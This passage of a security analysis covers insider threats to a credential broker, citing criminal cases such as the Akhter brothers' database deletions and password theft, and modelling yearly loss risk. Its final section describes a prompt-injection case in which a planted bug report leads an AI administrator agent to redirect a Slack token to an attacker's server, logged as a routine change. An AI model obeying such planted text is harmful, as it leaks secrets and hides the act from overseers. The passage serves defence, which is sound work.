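A broker's administrator could do all of this and also take other systems' credentials. Logs that Sharp couldn't alter would have been the most useful protection. The company should also have kept people with his level of access off the investigation until someone had ruled them out as suspects, although they often know the systems best.

A company also has to keep its logs long enough to cover a whole incident. GitGuardian cites a 2026 report by the Ponemon Institute in which insider incidents took 67 days on average to contain. A company that deletes its logs after 30 days may have lost its records of the beginning of an incident by the time it investigates.

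### The Akhter brothers

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter, who both had earlier convictions for computer crimes, worked for a company that supplied software to more than 45 US federal agencies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man* (2026), on 1 February 2025 Muneeb asked Sohaib for the password of someone who had filed a complaint with the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Their employer ran the complaints website. Sohaib queried its database and gave Muneeb the password in plain text, and somebody then used it to get into the complainant's email.

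A broker must be able to recover its master secrets because it has to send the actual secret to the target service. A website can avoid storing readable passwords by keeping a one-way code for each password and comparing codes at login.

On 18 February the company fired both brothers in an online meeting. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026) gives a timeline for the next hour. The company disabled Sohaib's account at about 4:50 p.m., but Muneeb could still connect five minutes later. Between 4:56 and 5:52 he deleted about 96 databases. At 4:59 he asked an AI tool how to clear the database servers' logs.

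The indictment also alleges that Muneeb copied about 5,400 usernames and passwords from the company's network, got into hundreds of email accounts, and was still using stolen logins in December 2025, more than nine months after he lost his job. He pleaded guilty to computer fraud and wire fraud in April 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter* lists his sentencing for 16 December. In May, a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy, password trafficking and illegally possessing a firearm.

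When a broker administrator leaves, the company therefore has to disable the account and replace every master secret the administrator could have copied. At the loss model's 15 minutes each, replacing all 200 takes 50 hours. With a reliable log, the company could replace only the secrets the administrator had read.

The case also shows a weakness of two-person rules, which depend on the two people acting independently. If any two employees could approve a request, the Akhters could have approved each other's. Choosing the second approver from another team is safer, though that person could still be a friend or relative of the first.

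### Other cases, and how thin the record is

An account name in a log doesn't prove who was using the account. After his employer fired him in May 2021, an IT contractor named Schultz impersonated another contractor to get a login and reset about 2,500 passwords, locking out thousands of people. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, investigators first looked into the account he had used. He received 24 months in prison.

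Criminals also recruit insiders. Claims Journal's *Former Ransomware Negotiator Pleads Guilty to Aiding Attackers* (2026) reports that Angelo Martino, who negotiated with ransomware groups on behalf of their victims, gave the BlackCat group confidential information about those victims for a share of the ransoms. He worked for DigitalMint and received 70 months in prison, according to *Former Ransomware Negotiator Sentenced to Nearly Six Years in Prison*. He sold his clients' negotiating positions rather than credentials, but criminals could offer a broker's administrator the same deal.

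Insiders can expose the same access through carelessness. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported in May that a CISA contractor had kept a public GitHub repository containing credentials for several highly privileged accounts in Amazon's government cloud.

This evidence is limited. None of these people worked at a secrets manager, a login provider or a credential broker, and only Martino was working for an outside criminal group. Prosecutions also leave out insiders whom nobody caught, and Sharp might have been harder to catch if his internet connection hadn't dropped.

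The cases therefore can't supply a rate for the loss model. Suppose 30 people have one of the roles in the table, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of stealing the secrets. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is about 3%, three times the model's figure for all break-ins at the broker. The real rate per person could easily be ten times lower or higher. But the total risk grows with the number of people who have access, so removing unneeded access reduces it whatever the rate is.

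### An AI agent as administrator

Companies may be tempted to let an AI agent run the broker because much of the work is routine, such as adding new agents and fixing rules that block legitimate calls. McDaniel (2026) argues in *AI Insider Threat* that an agent with trusted access already counts as an insider, because CISA, NIST and Carnegie Mellon's CERT division define the term by access and include unintentional harm.

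The agent could be dangerous even without bad intentions because, as GitGuardian points out, it can use its permissions for anyone who influences its instructions. Suppose the example company lets an agent repair failed connections in a proxy-design broker. An attacker files a bug report saying that Slack has moved to a new address, which is really the attacker's server. The agent updates the broker's rule for Slack, and the broker sends the Slack token to that server with the next request that uses the rule. The audit log would record the update as a routine change by an authorized administrator.

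The loss model uses a 1% yearly chance of a hijack. If one agent can administer the broker, this risk raises the chance of losing all 200 secrets from 1% to about 2%.

The Composio breach came close to an insider attack, since the attacker got in through an internal AI tool. But that tool was meant only to monitor and report, a much smaller role than administering the broker.

A second agent is a poor approver because the text that misled the first may also mislead the second, especially if both use the same model. The company can still save most of the work by having the agent draft rule changes. This requires that a person check each new address against a source other than the bug report, and that the agent have no permission to apply the change.
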